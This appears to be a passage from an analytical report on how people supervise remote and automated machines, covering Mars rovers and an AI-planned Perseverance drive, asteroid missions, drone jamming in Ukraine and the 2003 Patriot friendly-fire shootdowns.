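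The researchers fitted a model to infer each person's trust from their behaviour. They used it to estimate that people let the robot go ahead with 94% of hard attempts when their trust was high and 43% when it was low. A hard attempt was worth 1.25 points on average (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4) and interrupting it earned nothing, so interrupting was a poor choice unless the supervisor could see that this particular attempt would fail.

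In a second experiment, the robot asked for help with hard objects whenever the model's estimate of the chance that the supervisor's trust was high fell below about 73%. Eighteen people worked with both this robot and one that never asked. Their median score was 84 with the robot that asked and 69 with the other, and they reported more trust in the robot that asked. This is good evidence that asking can help, but it doesn't show that estimating trust was necessary, because the experiment had no robot that asked regardless of trust.

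The rule is also a questionable safeguard. The robot asks only when the supervisor distrusts it, so it goes ahead without asking when she trusts it and is least likely to intervene. That suits a game in which a failure loses four points. Where failures can injure people, a robot should ask whenever it is likely to fail, however much its supervisor trusts it.

The researchers excluded six of the 39 people in the first experiment and two of the 20 in the second, for reasons that included inattention, constantly checking their phones and not following instructions. Excluding them makes sense when fitting a model of trust, but inattentive supervisors still affect results at work, so the remaining participants probably give too favourable a picture of supervision there.

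Requests don't help with problems the machine fails to detect, such as the robot choosing the wrong tunnel. They may even make such mistakes harder to catch, because a supervisor who is used to getting requests may stop looking between them.

### Better alerts and training

Bogg and Birrell suggest reversing the usual alert, so that a vehicle sends a message when it is working as expected and none when its confidence is low. An advantage they do not mention is that the messages also stop if the link breaks, which gives the supervisor a reason to look. An ordinary alarm is silent both when the machine is healthy and when the link is broken. But a vehicle that was wrong with high confidence would keep sending messages, and in a large fleet a missing message could be easy to overlook unless the display drew attention to it.

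Designers could also reduce distractions. With *Attune*, a tool by Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), an operator watches videos of two robots while a camera tracks her eyes, and then explains why her gaze moved. The aim is to adjust the robots' behaviour so that, for example, one doing a harmless job does not distract her from one doing a risky job. Zhou and colleagues tested how well the tool describes an operator's attention, but it is still unknown whether the adjustments would help her catch more mistakes.

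Training addresses what a supervisor does after noticing a mistake. Results from experienced participants in the CSIRO study suggest that practice teaches people when to wait and where to send a robot, although those participants may also have differed from novices in other ways. Routine supervision alone is unlikely to be enough practice, because people supervising a reliable machine see few failures to learn from. None of the 18 studies in the lumberjack meta-analysis trained people by first exposing them to automation failures.

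An employer could provide that experience by inserting recorded failures into the video that supervisors watch. If a machine makes a serious mistake once a month, one staged failure per shift would give its supervisor about 20 times as much practice and let the employer measure how many failures she catches. The staged failures should include both robots that get stuck and robots that drive smoothly to the wrong place. They should end before the supervisor's commands reach a real machine, since stopping a healthy vehicle in traffic could cause an accident.

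## Spacecraft and planetary rovers

The Soviet Union trained the drivers of Lunokhod 1, the first rover on another world, on artificial lunar ground near Simferopol, in Crimea. They began driving the rover in November 1970. Each crew had a commander, a driver, a navigator, an engineer and an operator who kept the rover's antenna pointing at Earth. The radio signal took about 2.6 seconds to travel there and back, but the bigger problem was that the driver saw only a series of stills, up to about 20 seconds apart. At its top speed of two kilometres per hour, the rover could cover 11 metres between one still and the next.

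The crew made almost all the driving decisions. A Lunokhod rover could stop itself if it tilted too far, but it could not choose a path. Lunokhod 1 covered about 10.5 kilometres in ten months, and in 1973 Lunokhod 2 covered about 39 kilometres in four months. By the usual account, Lunokhod 2 was lost after its drivers steered it into a crater, where its open lid scooped up soil. The soil fell on the radiator when they closed the lid, and the rover overheated.

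Perseverance now holds the record for distance driven on another world, which NASA (2026) announced it had taken on 11 October 2026. *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (Gough, 2026) gives its total at that point as 45.22 kilometres. That distance took five and a half years, whereas a Lunokhod crew steering from slow still images had driven nearly as far in four months. The comparison is unfair to Perseverance because it spends much of its time drilling and examining rocks. Still, the Lunokhod drives are consistent with the lunar driving study by Litaker and colleagues, which found that a delay of a few seconds does not force operators to hand over the steering.

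A future Moon rover may have to drive itself because of the length of its journey and gaps in contact with Earth, even though signals to the Moon take no longer than they did in 1970. The *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025) describes a proposed rover, Endurance, that would travel 2,000 kilometres in about four years. The same journey would take 17 years at Lunokhod 2's pace. Endurance would need to drive at about one kilometre per hour, day and night, and the report concludes that people on Earth could not keep that up, partly because relay satellites would not always be available.

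### A day's work on Mars

Mars operators work in daily cycles. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* describes how the teams for Perseverance and its older sister Curiosity plan at three scales. A strategic plan sets milestones for the next two or three months, and a long-term plan covers the next three to five sols, or Martian days. The exact plan for the next sol comes last:

1. Data arrives from the rover, showing where it stopped and what condition it is in.
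2. Scientists propose observations, and engineers run simulations to see how many of them the rover has the power and time for.
3. The two groups agree on a plan, and the engineers turn it into commands and send them.
4. The rover carries out the commands, and the team learns what happened when the next data arrives.

Planners usually mark the route for a drive with waypoints no more than 100 metres apart, but "once the rover starts driving, it's on its own" (JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*, 2025).

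The operators are therefore in the loop during planning but not while the rover executes the plan, although they can veto some actions in advance. Perseverance's navigation software detects large rocks and steep slopes well but does not detect sand, according to NASA, so the day before a drive, planners mark sandy areas on the rover's map as "keep-out zones" for it to avoid.

Operators also set the conditions under which the rover must stop and wait for them. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, describe a case from late 2024, when Perseverance was climbing the highest hill of its mission. The rover measures its progress by tracking ground features from one picture to the next, a method called visual odometry. The ground on this hill was so bland that the software had nothing to track, and two drives ended early. For the third, the planners switched off the usual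 protection and required the software to succeed only once every 20 metres. They did this because the ground had proved firm and the rover's design allowed it to free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without advancing. After 26 metres the rover reached more varied ground and the tracking recovered.

Some of the delay comes from work schedules on Earth. The team also writes plans that cover several sols, typically for weekends and holidays when nobody is planning. In early 2022, one such plan took Perseverance 509.75 metres over three sols without any intervention from the ground, which NASA described as a record at the time. Errors in the rover's estimated position can build up over such a plan, and the engineers must prepare for more possibilities. They accept these drawbacks so that the rover is not idle while they are off work.

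### How the rovers' share of the driving grew

The first Mars rover, Sojourner, landed in 1997 and could only react to obstacles as it met them, according to *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026). Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, could plan routes around obstacles but did so for only about 5% of their driving, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) puts the figure at about 6.2% for Curiosity, which landed in 2012. All three sources put it at about 90% for Perseverance.

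The mission's own records give some reason for caution about the last figure. Maimone and colleagues also write that the rover has done over 90% of its driving autonomously, but their breakdown of the distance driven up to 11 December 2025 shows a lower share for the mode in which the rover finds its own way.

| Driving mode | Distance | Share | Average progress | Longest in one sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
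| The rover steers round hazards by itself | 31.9 km | 75.3% | 93 metres per hour | 403 metres |
| The rover follows a path from Earth but stops for hazards | 0.3 km | 0.6% | 91 metres per hour | 39 metres |
| The rover follows a path from Earth regardless | 9.9 km | 23.4% | 82 metres per hour | 93 metres |

Both 75% and 90% are far higher than 5%, but the paper does not explain the gap between them. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the 90% figure for the first 32.1 kilometres, so part of the difference could be a real fall on the steeper ground that came later, or the two figures could measure different things.

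The table also shows that steering itself helps Perseverance mainly by letting it travel farther in a sol. Planners can direct the wheels only over ground they can see well in the previous day's pictures, and their longest such drive was 93 metres. When the rover steers itself, it takes new pictures as it goes, so it can continue for more than 400 metres. It is only slightly faster, at 93 metres per hour instead of 82, and even that difference may come from the terrain, since planners tend to take over where the ground is difficult.

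Delay gives engineers a reason to delegate, but how much they delegate depends on what the machine can do. All five rovers were on Mars, so distance from Earth cannot explain the growth in autonomous driving. Spirit's drivers waited as long for a signal as Perseverance's, but their rover could not steer well enough to be given as much of the driving. Maimone and colleagues partly credit Perseverance's second onboard computer, which has a chip that speeds up image processing. According to JPL, earlier rovers also had trouble with obstacles close together and had to slow down as they approached them.

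The rover's share of the driving has also fallen when the terrain got harder. For two months in the spring of 2024, Perseverance could not use its self-driving mode because the slopes exceeded the 16 degrees its settings allowed or the rocks were too dense, so people planned every metre with the usual delay. The slope limit was cautious, based on how a test version of Curiosity had handled pure sand dunes. Engineers then revised the settings and the software, and the rover later climbed slopes of more than 20 degrees by itself.

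People also deal with most of the emergencies. When Opportunity sank into a sand ripple in 2005, engineers needed 39 sols of analysis, planning and commands to get it out (*Planetary Exploration 3.0*). In 2024, Perseverance slipped so badly on a hillside that looked easy that several drives failed. The planners saw rocks showing through the soil on the northern side, guessed that the footing would be better there, and got the rover to it partly by driving backwards and sideways to the slope. A rover stuck in sand gets no worse while it waits, so people have time to think despite the distance. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes the same division of work for faults inside a spacecraft, whose tasks include keeping itself safe while it requests recovery instructions from Earth.

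Trust matters between drives, when planners decide where to send the rover. Early in the mission, Perseverance's planners could send the rover about a kilometre straight through a rugged area called Séítah or take a longer route around it. They chose the longer route because they estimated that the rover could drive itself along it and would arrive sooner. Their confidence came mainly from earlier successful drives over similar ground, according to *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024). Because they had an alternative, they were relying on the automation by choice.

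### Choosing targets and keeping time

Rovers now make some scientific choices as well. *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) lists several. Spirit and Opportunity could search their own pictures for small whirlwinds called dust devils. Opportunity could pick out rocks for a closer look during long drives, and Curiosity can choose where to point ChemCam, which analyses rocks with a laser. Perseverance's X-ray instrument, PIXL, scans a rock point by point and spends longer on points whose composition looks interesting.

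These choices were automated for different reasons. A dust devil lasts only minutes, so nobody on Earth could order a picture of one in time. Scientists could choose a rock themselves after the next data arrived, since it would still be there, but the rover would have to stay where it was for another sol. Letting the rover choose avoids that delay, and the scientists still define what counts as interesting.

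*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* points out that longer measurements at the selected points do not test the points that the instrument passed over. The search robot that chose which rooms to show its operator raised the same problem. PIXL's brief readings of the other points help because the scientists can check its choices against them.

Since 5 October 2023, Perseverance has also managed part of its own schedule. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, explain that the ground team used to fix the times of the rover's activities in advance, but software called On Board Planner now adjusts them according to conditions on Mars and how long each activity actually takes. Chien and colleagues report much less idle time, and Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain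 in scientific productivity of more than 10%.

When a team fixes the start times of a rover's jobs in advance, the rover stands idle whenever the jobs finish early. Suppose a rover has three jobs to do before a fourth, and each can take anything from 20 to 40 minutes. The team must allow 40 minutes for each, so the fourth job starts after two hours. If the first three take 30 minutes each, the rover stands idle for half an hour. With a planner on board, the rover can start the fourth job as soon as it finishes the third, between one and two hours after it began. It wastes less time, but the team on Earth no longer knows what the rover is doing at a given minute.

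### What Mars operators said about planning

*Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* predicted this loss in 2021, two years before the new planner took over. Its researchers interviewed ten people who worked on Curiosity, six of whom also worked on Perseverance. They expected that as operators delegate more decisions, they will have "less information on the state of spacecraft during plan execution". Under the older way of working, the rover followed its plan so closely that the plan was almost as good as a live view. This was the researchers' forecast, not something the operators reported from experience.

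The interviews were about how people on Earth agree on a plan. Scientists usually begin with a rough idea and revise it as they learn how much power and time it would take and what others want. "We struggle with the science to engineering communication," said one operator, whose work included explaining the scientists' reasons to the engineers. The missions created some of these go-between roles months after operations had begun, when the need became obvious.

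Planning software usually assumes that people can state their goals completely at the start. If operators discover what they want only by comparing possible plans, a rover that plans from their first statement of goals may correctly carry out a plan they would have rejected. In a planning meeting, a scientist can withdraw a request when she learns that it would rule out the day's drive. If the rover makes that choice itself in the afternoon, her preference can affect it only if she anticipated the conflict that morning.

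The paper has "operational trust" in its title, but the researchers did not measure trust. They suggest that operators will trust a planning system more if it assesses risks accurately and explains them clearly, which is plausible but untested. Perseverance has now run its own timetable for three years, so researchers could test the forecast by asking operators, before each day's data arrives, what the rover did and when, and comparing their answers with those for a rover on a fixed schedule.

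### Routes planned by an AI model

In December 2025, engineers gave an AI model part of the planning that people on Earth usually do. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives, of 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, whose waypoints came from Anthropic's AI model Claude. The model used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and plotted a continuous route around them.

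The engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, which tested more than 500,000 variables, and reviewed the route themselves. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the reviewers made only minor changes. In its one example, pictures from the rover's cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had.

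JPL's summary says that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". That fits the first draft better than the route that Perseverance followed. The correction also shows why human review was useful, since a simulation can find only the hazards in its map, whereas the drivers had ground-level pictures that the model had not used. If a later version of the model is given the same pictures, it should make fewer such errors, and the reviewers will have less independent evidence to contribute.

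The planners used the model to save labour, not because delay forced them to. They had the information and the time to draw the route by hand, as they had done for years. They were also in the loop, since the rover would not move until they approved the route. The engineers estimate that the model would halve their route-planning time, but two drives are a small basis for that estimate. Some of the saving would also disappear if every route needed as careful a review as these two presumably had, and reviewers may start to look less closely after approving a hundred good routes in a row.

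### Two asteroids

The case for delegation is much stronger when events are fast. Hobbs and colleagues name landings and short fly-bys among the tasks that spacecraft must manage alone. When Perseverance landed on Mars in February 2021, its descent through the atmosphere took about seven minutes, and its signals took about 11 minutes to reach Earth. The rover had been on the surface for about four minutes by the time engineers learned that the descent had begun.

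Two asteroid missions show that the length of the signal delay is a poor guide to whether controllers on Earth or the spacecraft must make the decisions. In September 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide, to change the asteroid's orbit. DART steered itself for the last four hours, although its signals took only about 38 seconds to reach Earth. In February 2019, the Japanese spacecraft Hayabusa2 landed briefly on the asteroid Ryugu to collect a sample. Controllers on Earth steered it for most of its descent, even though signals took about 19 minutes.

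DART approached Dimorphos at about 6.1 kilometres per second. Its camera could not distinguish Dimorphos from the larger asteroid it orbits until about an hour before impact, when Dimorphos was barely more than one pixel wide. Ten minutes before impact, it was only about eight pixels wide. The software had to find the target, measure how far off course the spacecraft was, fire the thrusters and measure again, with increasing precision, until about two and a half minutes before impact.

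The onboard computer was necessary because of both the distance from Earth and the time people needed to work out a correction. The distance alone would have left some room for help from Earth, since a signal's round trip took 76 seconds and 47 round trips would fit into the last hour. But engineers would also have had to measure each picture, calculate a correction and check it, which normally takes a navigation team hours. The best pictures for aiming came in the last minutes, when there was least time for this work.

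Japanese controllers had another option because Hayabusa2 could approach Ryugu as slowly as they liked. It descended from 20 kilometres, falling at about ten centimetres per second for roughly the last five kilometres. Controllers compared its pictures with a model of Ryugu's surface to work out where it was, and sent corrections. They had started the descent about five hours late because of a problem they found beforehand, and sped up the first part to make up the time. At about 500 metres they gave the final permission to land.

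Hayabusa2 flew the last 45 metres of its descent without control from Earth. This took less than the 38 minutes a radio signal needed to travel to Earth and back, so operators could not have seen a picture from this stretch and sent a correction in time. The spacecraft guided itself by a reflective marker it had dropped on the surface months earlier, and touched down about a metre from the centre of its target.

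Hayabusa2 could also abandon a descent without a command from Earth. In a rehearsal in September 2018, its laser altimeter had trouble getting readings from Ryugu's very dark surface, and the spacecraft stopped descending at a height of about 600 metres and climbed away. Controllers had accepted in advance that it might abandon a good attempt because, unlike DART, it could try again.

Machines can usefully be compared by how far each travels before a reply from Earth can reach it, not counting the time people need to think.

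| Machine | Speed | Round-trip delay | Distance covered before an answer arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunokhod at top speed | 2 km per hour | 2.6 seconds | 1.4 metres |
| Perseverance steering itself | 93 metres per hour | 20 minutes (typical) | 31 metres |
| Hayabusa2 in its slow descent | 10 cm per second | 38 minutes | 230 metres |
| DART | 6.1 km per second | 76 seconds | 460 km |

The distance a craft travels while waiting for an answer from Earth matters relative to the room it has. Hayabusa2 could fall 230 metres in that time and, until it was close to the surface, still have kilometres to spare. Perseverance covers only 31 metres, but its software looks just 15 metres ahead, so by the time an answer arrived, the rover would have passed everything it could see when the request was sent. DART would have covered about 3,000 times the width of its target. Hayabusa2's controllers could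 keep most of the decisions by flying slowly, but DART had to arrive fast to move the asteroid.

### Moving the person closer

Another way to shorten the delay is to put the person nearer to the machine. An astronaut orbiting Mars could command robots on the surface without landing, which is the hardest and most dangerous part of the trip. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have rehearsed this for more than a decade, with astronauts on the International Space Station commanding robots in Europe. The station is only about 400 kilometres up, but the signals travel through relay satellites, so the round trip takes about 0.8 seconds.

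The early experiments tested direct control. In September 2015 the astronaut Andreas Mogensen used a force-feedback joystick to make a rover in the Netherlands put a metal peg into a hole with a fraction of a millimetre to spare. The first insertion took him about 45 minutes and the second about ten. In November 2019 Luca Parmitano used a similar control to drive a rover round a hangar and pick up rocks, while geologists on the ground advised him which to choose.

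Force feedback is difficult with a delay because a push that arrives late can drive the arm further in the wrong direction. DLR's software monitors the energy passing between the operator's controls and the arm, and adds damping whenever the delay would add energy. Parmitano managed with a delay about 30 times the 25-millisecond limit given by Fong and colleagues, though he had to move more slowly and cautiously. The amount of delay that direct control can tolerate therefore depends partly on the quality of the controls.

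DLR also tried the opposite approach in 2017 and 2018, when several astronauts supervised Rollin' Justin, a humanoid robot near Munich, as it inspected and serviced solar panels. Their tablet offered only the actions possible at that moment, and the robot planned how to carry out the one they chose. The later Surface Avatar experiments combined the two approaches. In July 2025, the astronaut Jonny Kim commanded four robots and could delegate whole tasks to them or control them directly.

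These experiments show that a few trained people can do useful work this way. They also gave astronauts a choice between delegating and steering, which a Mars rover's operators do not have during a drive. But ESA and DLR were testing whether the method works, and did not vary the delay to see whether it changed what astronauts delegated. With so few participants, they could hardly have measured a difference. Kim also had four robots to look after, which is a reason to delegate at any distance.

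A crew orbiting Mars could control a robot on the surface with little delay, but their time in contact with it would depend on the orbit. A spacecraft about 17,000 kilometres up stays above the same region of the planet, so its crew would have constant contact with a robot there and a round-trip signal delay of about 0.1 seconds. From 400 kilometres up, the delay would be much shorter, but the robot would be in view for at most about 17 minutes of each two-hour orbit. Without relay satellites, it would have to stop, follow a script or operate autonomously for the rest of the time.

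The astronaut would also be far from everyone who now helps with such work. Parmitano's geologists could answer him almost at once, but an astronaut at Mars could wait 40 minutes for a reply to a question about a rock, and so might have to choose the rock alone even when able to steer the robot by hand. In simulations described by Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the workload of astronauts and ground controllers generally rose with the delay between them, though planning and fault-finding software reduced that workload.

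## Military drones and air defence

Armed forces depend on automation when their operators are far away, when an enemy cuts the radio link, and when an attack is too fast for people to react. The argument that remote supervisors must rely on their machines is based only on distance, but a cut link or a fast attack can make people just as dependent on a machine close by.

### Flying by satellite

The crew of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone, can sit on another continent and control the aircraft through a communications satellite. A satellite that stays above one point on the equator orbits at about 35,800 kilometres, so a signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up and come down. Ground networks and equipment add to this delay. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* puts the usual one-way delay at 0.25 to 1.0 seconds. A pilot who moves the stick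 therefore waits half a second to two seconds to see the result.

The delay hardly matters while a drone circles at high altitude on autopilot, but it is a serious problem near the ground. For years, the US Air Force dealt with it by having a second crew beside the runway handle take-offs and landings over a direct radio link. Newer Reapers can instead take off and land automatically.

Thirtyacre (2021), in *The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency during Within-Visual-Range*, measured how delay affects a dogfight between two aircraft in sight of each other, a task that leaves pilots no time to wait. Twenty-nine experienced fighter pilots each fought 12 duels against a computer-controlled opponent in a virtual-reality simulator, 348 in all. Each pilot flew with six round-trip delays, from 0 to 1.25 seconds, without knowing which was in use, and the order varied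 between pilots. Half the duels began head-on at 450 knots and half began side by side at 250 knots.

Thirtyacre scored the pilots' positions near the end of each duel. A score of 1 meant the pilot was directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, and −1 meant the pilot was directly in front of it.

| Round-trip delay | Average score, high-speed start | Average score, low-speed start |
|---|---|---|
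| None | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 1 second | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 1.25 seconds | 0.13 | 0.19 |

In the high-speed duels, about half of the total loss in score came as the delay rose from 1 to 1.25 seconds, while the sharpest fall in the low-speed duels came between 0.75 and 1 second. Pilots with a delay rolled too far or not far enough, and struggled to control their speed because the throttle responded late. A high-speed duel allows a long, steady turn that needs fewer corrections, which may be why high-speed scores barely changed between 0.5 and 1 second.

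A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and the pilots often did not notice it. Thirtyacre calls that delay acceptable, but the shortest round trip he gives for a satellite link is twice as long. In preliminary tests with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots often flew into the ground, and some satellite links have delays longer than 1.5 seconds.

The average scores stayed positive even at the longest delay because the pilots had a better aircraft than their opponent. They pulled up to 11 g, while the opponent never exceeded 7.3 g. Thirtyacre estimates that in an evenly matched high-speed fight, a 1.25-second delay would lower a pilot's score from near zero to about −0.4, which would probably mean losing. The simulation left out weapons and sensors. Its pilots were used to sitting in their aircraft, so practice with delay might improve their results. One pilot averaged 0.67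 at the longest delay.

Thirtyacre recommends automating airspeed control and giving the pilot a predictive display. An air force might also automate the whole dogfight for reasons other than delay. In a 2020 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a computer program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, though the program had perfect information about its opponent's position.

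### When the link fails

An aeroplane that loses its link cannot stop and wait, so its crew programs a response beforehand. It typically circles or follows a set route for a while in case contact returns, then flies to a place where it can land or a crew can regain control. Small drones usually hover, land or return to where they took off.

Sometimes an aircraft fails to follow its programmed response. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost contact with its operators during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault prevented it from starting its programmed return. It flew about 37 kilometres and entered restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control from another ground station. In September 2009 operators lost control of a Reaper over northern Afghanistan. The pilot of a crewed fighter shot it down because it was heading out of the country's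 airspace.

Returning home is a sensible response when a drone loses contact by accident, but in war it means an enemy can turn back an armed drone simply by jamming its link.

### Jamming in Ukraine

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually carrying an explosive, that a pilot steers by live video. In Ukraine, the pilot is often within 20 kilometres of the target, so signal delay is negligible. But both armies jam the frequencies that these drones use, and hills and buildings block the signal as a drone descends. Pilots therefore tend to lose the picture just before impact, when they most need it.

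Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets. The rate varied with the part of the front and the pilot's skill, and jamming was only one cause of failure.

Some drones avoid radio jamming by unwinding a thin optical fibre behind them, which carries the video and the pilot's commands. Russia began using these drones widely in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The fibre adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Like the cables that underwater operators preferred to wireless links, it preserves the connection, so the pilot does not have to hand over decisions to automation.

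The other remedy is final guidance on board the drone. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and software tracks it and steers the drone for the last stretch, even if the link breaks. If a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour is 500 metres from the target when jamming cuts the link, nobody can call off the attack during the last 18 seconds. At two kilometres, that period would be 72 seconds, long enough for a civilian to walk up to the target.

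Kateryna Bondar of the research institute CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Ukrainian forces would need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. These figures do not come from a controlled comparison. Units may use the drones with autonomous navigation, which are more expensive, against easier targets or give them to better pilots, so the software may account for only part of the improvement.

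Final guidance was still far from universal in 2025. In July, the *Financial Times* reported that the company Auterion would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, so the kits would have covered fewer than 1% of them, though other companies also supplied final guidance.

Russia has also put guidance on board its drones. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. An enemy's description is weak evidence of how well a weapon works, but if this one is accurate, the V2U's software chooses the target as well as handling final guidance. Jamming gives both armies a reason to automate target selection, because a pilot who loses the link early in the flight never sees a target to choose.

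Pilots can use final guidance without trusting it. A pilot who suspects that the software will lose track of a tank among bushes might still switch it on, because without it a jammed drone would miss.

### Patriot's automatic mode

Air-defence crews can lose the chance to decide even when their links work perfectly. If a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres per hour comes into radar view 25 kilometres away, it arrives in 100 seconds, and a missile three times as fast arrives in 33 seconds.

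The US Army's Patriot system can fire with a person either in the loop or on the loop. In semi-automatic mode, it waits for an operator to approve each launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the history of the automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for over 35 years.

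The engineers who built Patriot adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and radar tracks are harder to identify. Early studies by Hawley and others suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when Patriot entered service in 1984 the Army advised against using it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which are too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Hawley thinks the experience left the Army with unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. He warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, and he says the Army did not act on it.

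### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what an RAF Board of Inquiry found. As the aircraft began its descent, an American Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew saw a symbol showing such a missile coming straight at them.

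The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The system sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself as friendly and got no reply. The track now met every criterion for a hostile missile, so the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The missile killed both men in the Tornado.

The Board found several causes:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because its designers had based them on missiles from around the world instead of those that Iraq had.
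- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification system that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
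- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had little reason to wait if they believed the symbol. The battery had also shot down a real ballistic missile the day before, according to FlightGlobal.

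It's unclear whether these operators had to approve the launch or only failed to stop it. The Ministry describes the crew as launching the missile, while Hawley's account implies that the battery was in automatic mode. In either case, they saw the same symbol, had the same minute to respond, and had no good way to check the machine's information.

The crew were beside their own radar and launchers, so signal delay did not shorten the minute they had. They needed that minute to find out whether the symbol was wrong, and a call through the neighbouring battery might have used up most of it. Speed can therefore make a veto useless even when the operators are on site. The crew in the Tornado case also lacked information, and the Board thought a better air picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

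US Central Command, which ran the war, reached similar conclusions. Its investigators found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

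On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Published accounts of the cause differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version, in which one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then reported a missile heading for its own position. Each report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

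In Hawley's version, electromagnetic interference had created a false track; the radar had not mistaken the jet for a missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

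If Central Command is right, several people made the same wrong decision, and their agreement looked like independent confirmation even though they all used the same kind of system. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire, and the safeguard that commanders added after the Tornado accident helped cause the second one. Hawley's version explains how operators could mistake a slower jet for a fast missile, which Central Command's summary does not.

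The accounts also differ on blame. Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in charge because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias. The board treated the officer's veto as a real safeguard, but Hawley doubted that anyone in the officer's position could have used it.

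### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

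Even a very accurate system is dangerous when friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles. Suppose Patriot mistook only one flight in every 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, that would produce about four false missiles alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of the missiles shown on the screens would be friendly aircraft.

After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission. Iraq fired no more of them, so the rule was never tested. The Air Force had lost confidence in the system and could stop relying on it, but troops on the ground would still have depended on it if Iraq had fired again.

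The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control, better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Ministry of Defence reported that Britain was modifying the Tornado to add a cockpit warning for every kind of identification failure. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing in July 2003 had found that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills officers needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

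Hawley writes that by 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and begun teaching operators to question its classifications. But it had not made training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Operators in tests continued to have incidents like those of 2003, particularly when a test departed from its script.

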